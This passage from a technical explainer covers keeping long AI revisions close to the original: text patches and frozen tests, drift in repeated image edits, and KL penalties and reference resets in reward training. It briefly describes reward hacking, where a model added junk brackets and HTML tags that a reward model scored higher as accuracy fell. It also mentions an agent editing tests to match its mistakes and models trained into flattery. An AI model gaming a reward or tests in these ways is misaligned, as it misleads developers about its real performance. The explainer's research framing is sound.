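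After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This outside check raised the share of chains that ended with every test passing from 51% to 59%. But for each model, the share in which a previously passing test failed at some point also rose, by three to nine percentage points. A repair is also a revision, so the old tests have to run again after it.

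### A procedure for long revisions

These results suggest four steps for keeping a long job close to its original. None of the experiments tests all four together.

| Step | What it prevents or catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for patches, not rewrites | Unrelated changes scattered through a new version | Other passages that now need changing too |
| Have a program copy the rest | Accidental changes outside the patch | Errors inside the patch |
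| Run frozen tests | Loss of anything the tests cover, however old | Anything without a test |
| Compare the whole with the original | Small edits that add up, and losses with no test | Unauthorised changes, if nobody kept a log |

A *patch* states which passage to replace and what to put there. The model should quote the old passage exactly, so that a program can find it, replace it and copy everything else unchanged. If the quoted passage doesn't appear exactly once, the program should reject the patch and request another. This check also catches a model that is wrong about what the current version contains.

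Copying by program matters more as documents get longer. Suppose a model makes one mistake for every 10,000 words it copies. If it rewrites a 5,000-word report to change 100 words, it will make about half a mistake on average in copying the other 4,900. After twenty such revisions, there will be about ten mistakes in text it wasn't asked to change. If the model writes patches instead, a program copies that text without mistakes, though the model can still get the 100 words wrong each time.

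A patch can also be too small. If someone changes a project's start date, the end date and payment schedule may have to move as well. The benchmark in *What Else Needs Fixing?* tests whether models update everything that depends on a change, and ordinary methods succeeded in 68% to 93% of cases. The prompt should ask for the smallest complete change, and the reviewer should check the passages connected to that change.

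Patches can also pile up. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, updated a customer-service agent's standing instructions ten times. One method patched the plain text. The other mapped how the rules were connected, checked each change against the connected rules, and dealt with duplicates and contradictions. Before any updates, the agent solved 9% of the test tasks on all three attempts. Patching the plain text raised this to 19%, and using the map raised it to 66%. The patched instructions were also 1.6 times as long. The experiment covers one model and one kind of work, and the methods used different amounts of computing, but it suggests that a document needs an occasional tidy-up as well as patches, and a tidy-up calls for a fresh comparison with the original.

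The frozen tests should cover everything the original had to do, plus each authorised addition. They should be kept where the AI can't edit them, so that an agent can't change a test to match a mistake. If an authorised change makes an old test out of date, the person who approved the change should update the test. For a document, the tests can be simple checks for figures, names and required wording, although DriftBench showed that a plan can repeat its spending limit and still exceed it.

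The last step is to compare the whole current version with the original and the log of authorised changes. This check was necessary for the arguments in the 11-round study because almost every edit was acceptable on its own. How often to do it depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how much work the check takes. The comparison should cover the contents as well as the lines of text. After a model has split a ledger into separate files and merged them again, the entries may be in a different order, and a line-by-line comparison would mark nearly all of them as changed. A short program can match the entries by date and payee, then list those that are missing or have a different amount.

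## Checking edited images against the first image

An AI image editor usually redraws the whole picture, even when the user asks only for a different jacket. A typical editor compresses the old picture into a smaller grid of numbers. It then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the compressed picture and the instruction, and expands the result back into pixels. The editor therefore redraws the wall behind the jacket instead of copying it, though the new wall may look the same.

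Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, measured how much this matters. They gave Qwen-Image-Edit, an openly available editor, 1,053 editing tasks and compared everything outside the requested region with the original. Their measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and MSE is the average squared difference between two pictures, then

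$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels (dB), and higher is better. After one edit, the rest of the picture scored 12.1 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 25% of the range from black to white. Part of this probably comes from small shifts and zooms, which change many pixels without making a picture look damaged. The editor did better at the higher resolution it prefers, with 22.3 dB, or about 8%, on a sample of 160 edits. Even FLUX.1 Fill, a model made to fill in a marked region, changed the rest of the picture by about 2%, because compressing and expanding a picture loses some detail.

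Repeated editing adds another source of error. Developers usually train editors on clean pictures, but from the second edit onwards an editor works on its own output. In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) argue that each round's small flaws take the input further from the editor's training data. Many rounds alone don't necessarily cause visible damage, though. In one test, they had the editor FLUX.2 Klein replace a dog with a cat, move the scene from a living room to a beach, and then reverse both changes, ten times over. The picture still looked clean after 40 edits because nothing in it had to be preserved for more than two rounds, but the final dog and living room were not the original ones.

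### A score that improves while the picture drifts

*Agent Banana* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI image editors on 96 sessions of three edits each, using very large photographs. After each edit, the researchers compared the new picture with the previous one. They used a standard method to separate the pixels that had changed a lot from those that had changed little, then treated the second group as the background and calculated PSNR on it.

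For several editors, this score rose from one turn to the next, although the pictures became less faithful to the first one. Ye and colleagues suggest that each redrawing moves the background closer to the textures and style that the editor tends to produce. Once the background is close to that style, another redrawing changes it less, so the score rises. This is a hypothesis, and the series has only three turns, but a step check would give rising scores as a picture approached an attractor.

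For example, suppose a wall has a brightness of 0.40, the editor tends to paint walls at 0.60, and each edit closes half the remaining gap:

| Edit | Brightness of the wall | PSNR against the previous picture | PSNR against the first picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 20.0 dB | 20.0 dB |
| 2 | 0.550 | 26.0 dB | 16.5 dB |
| 3 | 0.575 | 32.0 dB | 15.1 dB |

The way the score picks out the background may also hide damage. A badly damaged patch of wall changes a lot, so the method may count it as part of the edit and leave it out of the score.

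Ye and colleagues' own system, Agent Banana, cuts out the area around the object being edited, edits only that piece and blends it back in. Its background score stayed nearly constant over the three turns. Agent Banana scored 0.871 on a separate measure of whether objects outside the request kept their attributes, only slightly above the 0.861 of Nano Banana Pro, a commercial editor from Google. It followed instructions less well than Nano Banana Pro, scoring 0.849 against 0.911.

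### A contract made from the first picture

ConserveEdit is a program that runs around an existing editor and decides which of its results to keep. Before the first edit, it draws up what Jiang and colleagues call a contract, using the original picture $x_0$ and the user's instruction:

$$C = (G, A, P, \epsilon, \tau)$$

Suppose the instruction is to replace a lamp beside a framed, captioned portrait. $G$ lists the requested changes, here the new lamp. $A$ is the region that may change, which covers the lamp and a narrow border for its shadow and reflections. $P$ lists what the edit must preserve, such as the face and the caption. $\epsilon$ sets how far each protected item may differ from the original, and $\tau$ sets how well the result must match the request. The program may later adjust the edges of the region, but it can't drop a protected item or relax a limit without recording the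 change.

Each round then works as follows:

1. The editor produces several candidates $\tilde{x}$ from the current picture $x_t$, each from different random noise.
2. The program pastes only the authorised region of each candidate into the current picture. If the mask $W$ is 1 where the new pixels go, 0 where the old ones stay, and in between along soft edges, the result is

$$x^+ = W \odot \tilde{x} + (1 - W) \odot x_t$$

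where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

3. The program applies three separate tests, for drift, progress and quality:

$$D_k(x_0, x^+) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every protected item } k$$
$$f(x_0, x^+) - f(x_0, x_t) \ge \delta$$
$$q(x^+) \ge q_{\min}$$

4. If any candidates pass all three, the program keeps the one that has made the most progress. Otherwise it rolls back to $x_t$, records which tests failed and tries a repair.

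$D_k$ measures how far a protected item has drifted from the original, $f$ measures how well the picture fulfils the request, and $q$ measures how visible the edges of the pasted region are. The drift test is a cumulative check, while the progress test is a step check because it compares the new picture with the current one.

The repair depends on what went wrong. If a candidate altered a face that overlaps the authorised region, the program removes the face from the region. If the candidates failed only on progress, it widens the region by one pixel, up to three times. In other cases it tries again with new random noise.

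### What the design guarantees

By Proposition 1, every pixel outside the authorised region stays exactly as it was in the original, and every accepted picture keeps each protected item within its limit $\epsilon_k$, for any editor and any number of rounds. The first part holds because $W$ is zero outside the region, so each round copies those pixels unchanged from the previous picture, starting with the original. The second part holds because the program tests every accepted picture directly against $x_0$. The proposition doesn't cover how good the picture looks inside the region, or changes that the chosen measures can't detect.

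Proposition 2 concerns a common alternative, which is to combine progress and drift in a single score

$$J = f - \lambda D$$

and accept any picture that raises it. Suppose the current picture has no drift, the drift limit is 0.02 and the minimum progress is also 0.02. With a weight $\lambda$ of 10, a candidate with progress of 0.8 and drift of 0.05 raises the score by 0.3, so the rule accepts it despite drift of two and a half times the limit. A candidate with progress of 0.1 and drift of 0.02 passes both tests, but the rule rejects it because its score falls by 0.1. Jiang and colleagues prove that no positive weight accepts exactly the candidates that pass both tests, as long as the request is still far enough from complete. In general,

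$$\lambda < \frac{1 - f(x_t)}{\epsilon} \ \text{ lets in some excessive drift,} \qquad \lambda \ge \frac{\delta}{\epsilon} \ \text{ rejects some acceptable edits}$$

and when $\delta$ is smaller than $1 - f(x_t)$, every weight meets at least one of these conditions. In practice, careful tuning can make up most of the difference. In their simulation, a masked version of the single score with a weight of 64 succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the separate tests on the same scenes.

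A supplementary proposition shows that if the drift test compared each new edit with the current picture, drift could reach $T\epsilon$ after $T$ rounds, as with any other step check.

### How much of the benefit comes from the mask

The 1,053 tasks come from MagicBrush, a public collection of edits. Each task has a photograph, an instruction, a hand-drawn mask and a target picture that shows the edit done well. Jiang and colleagues used image embeddings to compare each result with the target. They also scored how well the change matched the instruction.

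| Method | Similarity to the target | Match with the instruction | Left the picture unedited | Calls to the editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct edit | 0.67 | 0.058 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Naive loop, with each output fed back in | 0.49 | 0.058 | 0% | 3.4 |
| One edit, pasted through the mask | 0.85 | 0.069 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Masked candidates, single score | 0.85 | 0.083 | 12% | 6.8 |
| ConserveEdit | 0.85 | 0.081 | 13% | 6.9 |
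| The original, with no edit | 0.87 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The last row shows that leaving the photograph unedited gets a higher similarity score than any of the edits in the table, because most of each target is identical to the original. The score is good for detecting damage to the rest of the picture, but it doesn't show whether the lamp has changed.

A single masked edit did as well on similarity as ConserveEdit, which made almost seven calls to the editor, so the improvement from 0.67 to 0.85 comes from the mask. Trying several candidates improved the match with the instruction, but choosing between them by a single score worked as well as ConserveEdit, and the two methods produced identical pictures in 92% of the tasks. The naive loop's score of 0.49 partly reflects the low resolution. At the higher resolution, on the sample of 160 edits, the loop scored 0.75 and one direct edit scored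 0.79.

The strict drift test was useless without a mask, because all 8,424 unmasked candidates changed the background by more than the limit and the program rejected them. An editor that redraws the whole image can't pass a strict comparison with the original, however well it carries out the request.

MagicBrush can't show exactly how much drift a check lets through, because nobody knows precisely which pixels each edit should change. So Jiang and colleagues also built a simulation with 200 simple scenes, each containing an object with a shadow, a disc representing a face and a striped block representing text. A simulated editor recoloured the object and added random noise, colour casts and small shifts. A run counted as a success if it changed the object enough and kept everything else very close to the original.

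| Check | Reference for the drift test | Success | Drift of the face and text (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Current picture | 50.7% | 4.26 |
| No mask | Original | 46.0% | 3.99 |
| Mask | Current picture | 61.3% | 0.55 |
| Mask | Original | 61.8% | 0.51 |

Without a mask, drift kept growing with the number of edits when each edit was checked against the current picture, as the supplementary proposition predicts. With a mask, the choice of reference made a statistically detectable (p = 0.015) but tiny difference to drift. Outside the mask, the current picture is still identical to the original, so checking against either gives the same result there. The results can differ only where the authorised region overlaps something protected.

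The mask's value also depends on how much noise the editor adds. When the simulated editor added none, the unmasked drift test succeeded 89.7% of the time and ConserveEdit only 60.0%, because an inaccurate mask left part of the object unchanged. At the highest noise level, the drift test succeeded 28.0% of the time and ConserveEdit 60.3%. A better editor could make masks less useful, at least when the masks are inaccurate.

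### Faces, text and refusals to edit

The separate tests helped most when the mask was unreliable. Jiang and colleagues picked out 90 tasks in which a face or some text lay close to the area being edited. With hand-drawn masks, all three masked methods managed a successful edit without altering a face or text in 80% to 83% of cases. They then let other models find the object and draw the mask:

| Method with automatic masks | Altered a protected face or text | Left the picture unedited |
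|---|---|---|
| One masked edit | 48% | 18% |
| Masked candidates, single score | 4% | 68% |
| ConserveEdit | 2% | 32% |

The single-score method protected faces mainly by leaving images unedited, and it succeeded in 23% of the tasks, compared with 53% for ConserveEdit. ConserveEdit's drift test identifies which face or piece of text has changed, while the single score shows only that the total was too low. The program can therefore remove the changed item from the region and try again, as it did in 44 of the 90 tasks. This comparison is the best evidence for separate tests, though it comes from a small part of the collection.

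The drawback of strict checking is that it refuses some edits. Across all 1,053 tasks, ConserveEdit left 13% of the pictures unedited with hand-drawn masks and 41% with automatic ones. For most of the pictures left unedited with automatic masks, the program never called the editor because it couldn't find the object or draw a stable mask around it. When it did find a region, that region matched the hand-drawn mask poorly. On average, the two overlapped in only 31% of their combined area.

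With hand-drawn masks, the refusals came mostly from the progress test, which rejected many good edits, including a successful change to red hair and a frog in a toilet. The test did worst on removals, where ConserveEdit refused 55% of requests. It checks whether the edit brought the picture closer to the words of the instruction, but the words "remove the dog" still describe a dog. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the progress test with one based on object detection, the refusals on removals disappeared, but ConserveEdit then refused 47% of requests to add something.

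The accepted pictures have problems too. The new part often doesn't line up with the old one, because the editor redraws the whole scene. In the worst cases, a hat was cut off at the edge of the mask and a tiled floor ended abruptly. A stricter test for visible edges rejected every picture that ConserveEdit had accepted. A program can insert a patch into text without leaving a visible join, but a patch in a picture has to match the light, texture and perspective around it.

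### Mixing the first picture with the previous one

Instead of testing the finished picture, an editor can use the original while it draws. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Consistent Image Editing*, steer the early steps of each edit towards a mixture of the first picture and the previous one. If $X_0$ is the first picture and $X_{k-1}$ the result of the last edit, the mixture is

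$$X_{\text{dual}} = X_0 + \lambda (X_{k-1} - X_0)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.7, so the mixture is 30% original and 70% previous version. Their examples show the editor struggling to make the requested changes when its only guide is the original. Flaws built up when it used only the previous version.

They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. After four edits, the mixture scored 5.6 and guidance from the previous version alone scored 9.9. However, the edited pictures were almost equally similar to the originals, at 0.894 with the mixture and 0.892 with the previous version alone. Including the original therefore did more to keep the pictures looking natural than to preserve their particular content.

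The benefit also took a few rounds to appear, so, as with documents, results from the first round were a poor predictor of results over several. After one edit, the mixture scored 2.6, worse than the 1.0 of a rival method, FlowEdit. By the fourth edit, FlowEdit's score had worsened to 14.5.

A fixed mixture, like any constant pull towards the original, also works against authorised changes. If the previous edit turned a blue door red, 30% of the guide still shows a blue door. Applying the pull only in the first few drawing steps lets the editor overcome it in later steps.

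### A teacher that sees the original

Dorfman and colleagues use the original only during training. Their method, ACEdit, trains an editor, the student, on series of ten edits in which it works on its own output, as it would in real use. A second editor, the teacher, guides the training. At edit $e$, the two receive different things:

$$\text{student: } (I_{e-1},\, c_e) \qquad \text{teacher: } (I_0,\, c_1, c_2, \dots, c_e)$$

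The student model is given its own last picture and the latest instruction, while the teacher model is given the clean original and every instruction so far. Checked against the teacher's inputs, an edit from several rounds ago is still an authorised change, but a yellow tint that has gradually appeared in the student's pictures is an error.

There is no single correct picture for each step, since there are many good ways to add a lamp, so the training uses a form of distillation that doesn't need one. The program adds noise to the student's picture, and two models predict how to remove it: the teacher, and a third model trained to imitate the student's current output. The difference between their predictions shows how to change the student's pictures to make them more like what the teacher would produce. Training used 96 synthetic pictures and took about four and a half hours on a single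 graphics processor.

Dorfman and colleagues then tested the student on 252 real photographs, with ten edits to each. A judge model rated the final pictures from 1 to 5. They also trained versions that gave the teacher or the student different pictures to work from:

| Version | Kept what nobody asked to change | Carried out the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Editor before this training | 3.03 | 3.31 |
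| ACEdit | 3.85 | 3.38 |
| Teacher also sees the previous picture | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| Teacher sees only the previous picture and latest instruction | 2.28 | 3.23 |
| Student also sees the original | 4.08 | 2.80 |

When the teacher was given the previous picture, training left the editor worse at preserving content than before. An editor is supposed to keep whatever the instruction doesn't mention, so a teacher given a damaged picture preserves the damage too. When the student was given the original, it started to undo earlier edits. A stool that turned yellow at the third edit was blue again by the sixth. The preservation score still rose, because undoing an authorised change brings the picture closer to the original.

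The gain was smaller on another set of 100 sessions, which included changes to the style or weather of the whole scene. ACEdit completed all ten edits in 53 sessions and the untrained editor in 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When updating the source works better

Dao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFlow*, got a result that seems to point the other way. Their method first runs a picture backwards into noise and records the path. It then draws the edited picture from that noise while staying close to the recorded path. At each step, the direction of drawing is

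$$V^{\text{edit}} = V^{\text{src}} + \alpha (V^{\text{tar}} - V^{\text{src}})$$

where $V^{\text{src}}$ leads back to the source picture, $V^{\text{tar}}$ leads towards the requested one, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

For a series of edits, they compared two sources. One was the first picture's path, which they kept throughout while lengthening the description of the desired picture with each request. The other was the path from the previous edit. In their example, both worked for the first two edits. The third edit turned a tiger into a stuffed tiger, and the fourth added a scarf. By then the version with the fixed source had lost more of the original layout, while the version with the updated source had kept it. The evidence is one series of four pictures with no measurements, so it shows that a fixed source can do worse but not how often.

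Dao and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between the directions $V^{\text{tar}}$ and $V^{\text{src}}$. When the description of the desired picture has less in common with the source, the two directions are further apart and the source's path helps less to preserve the layout. If the source is the previous picture, each edit has only a small difference to cover.

In SteerFlow, the editor turns the source into the next picture, so it helps if the source already contains the earlier edits. ACEdit gives its student the latest picture for the same reason, and the student did worse when it also saw the original. ACEdit's gain comes from giving the clean original to the teacher, which judges the result. Dao and colleagues didn't test such a separate judge, and four edits may be too few for errors inherited from the previous picture to show.

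ACEdit's teacher must treat up to ten edits as one large change to the original, which resembles the problem with SteerFlow's fixed source. This probably still works because the training edits were all local, such as recolouring a stool, and because the teacher only has to correct an image the student has already generated. It might be less reliable after a series of edits that replaced the main subject several times.

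All these comparisons are harder when a request affects the whole picture. If the user of the portrait asks for softer light, the authorised region is the entire photograph, so a mask protects nothing. A face-recognition test against the original can still check whether the edited photograph shows the same person. But Jiang and colleagues set their limit for faces using very small changes, such as a 2% shift in brightness, so a real change of lighting might exceed it. The user would then have to approve a looser limit for the face and record it in the contract.

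## Penalising distance from the starting model during training

To keep a model from changing too much during reward training, developers often subtract a penalty from its score that grows with its KL divergence from a reference policy. The reference is usually the model from the start of that training, which makes the penalty a kind of cumulative check. Some developers periodically replace the reference with a newer copy of the model, and others leave the penalty out.

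### The objective and its solution

The score used in training is usually a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer really wants. Write $r(y)$ for the proxy reward of answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy and $b$ for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

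The first term is the average proxy reward of the model's own answers. With $b = 0.5$, each extra unit of KL divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by at least 0.5.

This problem has an exact solution, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take the reference policy's probabilities, multiply each by $e^{r(y)/b}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

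$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = b \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + b \log Z$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi) = b \log Z - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi = p$ and positive otherwise, so $p$ is the best policy.

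If one answer's proxy reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^{1/b}$. That factor is 2.7 when $b = 1$, 7.4 when $b = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $b = 0.1$. A real model rarely reaches $p$ exactly, because it has to use the same weights for every prompt.

### Why the proxy works best near the starting model

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to build a proxy for human preferences. The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, then learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts people's choices:

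$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

A score that is 1 higher corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer that answer.

People compared only answers that the starting model tends to write. As training changes the policy, it produces more answers unlike these, and their scores are less reliable. The errors don't cancel out, because training makes high-scoring answers more common and so favours those that the reward model rates too highly.

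Developers call the result *reward hacking*. In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model learned to add excessive brackets and new HTML tags to its answers to maths problems. The model that judged the answers gave them higher and higher scores while their accuracy fell. A KL penalty discourages such answers because the starting model would almost never write them.

### A limit on each update

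Many training methods also limit how far the model moves in a single round of updates. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program works out each answer's advantage $A$, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With $\rho$ as the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, GRPO maximises the average of

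$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

The clip function replaces any $\rho$ outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Once the probability of a good answer has risen by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, raising it further adds nothing to the score for that batch.

Each new batch starts from the updated model, so the changes can compound. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) sets the upper end of the clipping range at 1.4. An answer that gained the full factor in five successive batches would become 5.4 times as likely, and after ten batches 29 times. Clipping therefore checks each step, but only loosely, because it removes the incentive to go beyond the range without preventing it. A penalty with a fixed reference covers the total change.

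As before, the program estimates the divergence from sampled answers, but it often uses a formula that can't go below zero. If $u$ is an answer's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy, the answer contributes

$$u - \log u - 1$$

For the contract clause, a "shall" answer contributes 0.095 and a "may" answer 0.636, and the average is again 0.311.

### What reference resets add up to

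In a *reference reset*, the developer makes the current model the new reference and continues training. Ackermann and colleagues work out where this leads if each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\pi_i$ the model after round $i$. The symbol $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1". The first two rounds give

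$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/b}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/b} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/b}$$

and after $i$ rounds

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_0\, e^{ir/b} = \pi_0\, e^{r/(b/i)}$$

This is the solution for one round with a penalty of strength $b/i$ on distance from the starting model. Ten rounds at full strength therefore produce the same model as one round at a tenth of the strength.

Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one. The starting model gives the bad answer 1% of the time, but the reward model scores it 1 higher than the good one. With $b = 0.5$, each round multiplies the odds of the bad answer by $e^2$, or 7.39:

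| Round | Share of bad answers | KL divergence from the previous round's model | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |

If the reference were fixed, the share would settle at 7% however long training continued. Resetting the reference lets the share keep rising, even though no step has a divergence above 0.42.

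The arithmetic is the same if the 1% answer is a correct solution that the reward rightly scores higher. In that case, the fixed reference keeps the model at 7% correct answers, and the resets raise it to 80%. Whether a reset helps therefore depends largely on whether the reward is still accurate for the answers the model has begun to write.

### The case for moving the reference

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moved the reference in direct preference optimisation, or DPO. This method trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, it minimises

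$$-\log \sigma\!\left(b \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - b \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The loss falls when the model favours $w$ over $l$ more strongly than the reference does. In practice, both answers often become less likely during training, so probability moves to other answers that nobody compared. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggested that restarting the comparison from a newer reference could interrupt this process.

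Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. One copies the current model into the reference after a set number of steps. The other blends the weights after every step:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \pi + (1 - \alpha)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Values of $\alpha$ around 0.5 to 0.6 worked well in tests on a small model. At 0.6, only about 1% of the original reference remains in the blend after five steps, so the starting model soon has almost no influence.

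Moving the reference raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general benchmarks by 9.5 points for DPO and by 15.1 and 2.3 points for two related methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared models at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and GPT-4 rated those trained with a moving reference higher on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The same distance from the original can therefore do more or less damage depending on how the model was trained.

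In long training runs, a fixed reference can also stop progress. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. The KL term increasingly dominated the loss, and the updates shrank. When they extended the first run, scores on a set of programming problems suddenly dropped. Resetting the reference to a more recent version of the model restored progress, and they repeated this when results worsened or levelled off.

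By the end, the model's scores had risen by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. It's hard to say how much the resets contributed, because each one also cleared the optimiser's record of recent updates, and several coincided with new training data, a changed reward or more answers per prompt. The second run kept the first run's settings and still improved, but its reset changed both the reference and the optimiser. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a much larger reasoning model, describes updating the reference periodically for a similar reason, which is that the model can move a long way from where it began over thousands of steps.

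In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why a fixed reference can stall training even when the penalty is weak. Basic reward training changes common answers faster than rare ones. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, a decent one has 0.9 and 80%, and a poor one has 0 and 10%. A small update raises the average reward by making the decent answer more common and the other two rarer. As the best answer gets rarer, the model has fewer chances to learn from it.

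Huang and colleagues prove that this can make training extremely slow. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet the number of updates needed grows exponentially as the developer asks for a result closer to the best. Penalising distance from the starting model doesn't help. The penalty must be weak enough to allow a nearly perfect final policy, and a penalty that weak takes effect only after the model has almost stopped giving the best answer.

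Resets let the developer use a strong penalty in every round and still reach the best answer eventually. If every round reaches its optimum, the average reward after $t$ rounds is within

$$\frac{b \ln C}{t}$$

of the maximum, where $C$ is the average number of tries that the starting model needs to produce a best answer. With $C = 6$ and $b = 0.5$, the gap is at most 0.09 after ten rounds. Huang and colleagues also show that a version of the result holds when the rounds are only approximately solved. But "best" here means best according to the reward used in training. If the reward prefers a bad answer, the theorem describes an efficient route to it.

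### Why resets can beat a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with an imperfect reward. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train the ordinary reward model and evaluated the final summaries. The table shows how often it rated those summaries above reference summaries.

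| Model | DPO, fixed reference | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models trained with GRPO by 8 to 16 points. The gains from TR-DPO were much smaller than in the original study, and two models did slightly worse with it.

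According to the reset formula, a weaker fixed penalty should have the same effect as resets. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed strengths on the 1B model, and none matched the resets. Lowering the penalty in steps to $b/i$ helped but did not match them either. They also compared a fixed penalty of 0.06 with resets at 0.3, which should lead to the same policy after five full rounds. After 1,200 updates, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, the score used in training, roughly as the formula predicted. However, the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward, the measure of summary quality.

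Ackermann and colleagues' explanation concerns the *gradient*, which measures how quickly the reward changes as the weights change. At a sharp peak, a slight change to the weights loses a lot of reward. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the proxy, since a tiny change in an answer seldom makes a large difference to its real quality. Within each round, the gradient jumped, then shrank once the reward had stopped rising. As it shrank, the reward model's errors on the current answers also fell, so the next round started in a region where the proxy was more accurate. This pattern fits the explanation, though it doesn't prove that flatter regions caused the better summaries.

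The training method also affects how much a reset matters. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares fixed and moving references for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Keeping the reference fixed lowered the score of the paper's own method, GGPO, by 13.6 points and that of a related method, AGRO, by 3.6 points, but made essentially no difference to GRPO. GGPO and AGRO use the reference to calculate the targets that the model trains on, while GRPO uses it only in a separate penalty. A gain from resets under one method may therefore not carry over to another.

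### When the newer reference carries errors

Ackermann and colleagues' results were less favourable to resets on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences and judged the final answers against reference answers:

| Qwen 2.5 model | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
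| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets were slightly ahead for the smallest model and behind for the other two. The researchers then repeated the process twice for the 1.5B model, training a new reward model each time. Resets were behind by 2.8 points in one repetition and ahead by 3.9 in the other. Resets did best with the most accurate of the three reward models. Three runs are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern agrees with the worked example, in which extra rounds amplify whatever earns a high reward.

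Fu and Xue (2026) argue in *TPMM-DPO* that a reference model can also pass on mistakes from earlier rounds in iterative DPO, where the model from each round becomes the reference for the next. For instance, if wrong labels have trained the model to prefer flattering answers, the next round measures distance from that flattering model. It therefore penalises a return to the original behaviour, and any new errors add to the old ones.

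They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds and deliberately reversing some of the preference labels. After each round, the model wrote new answers, and a larger reward model ranked them to make the next round's data. The table gives the win rate against the model before any DPO. The last column shows results for their own method, TPMM-DPO, which uses a weighted average of the current and earlier models as the reference.

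| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

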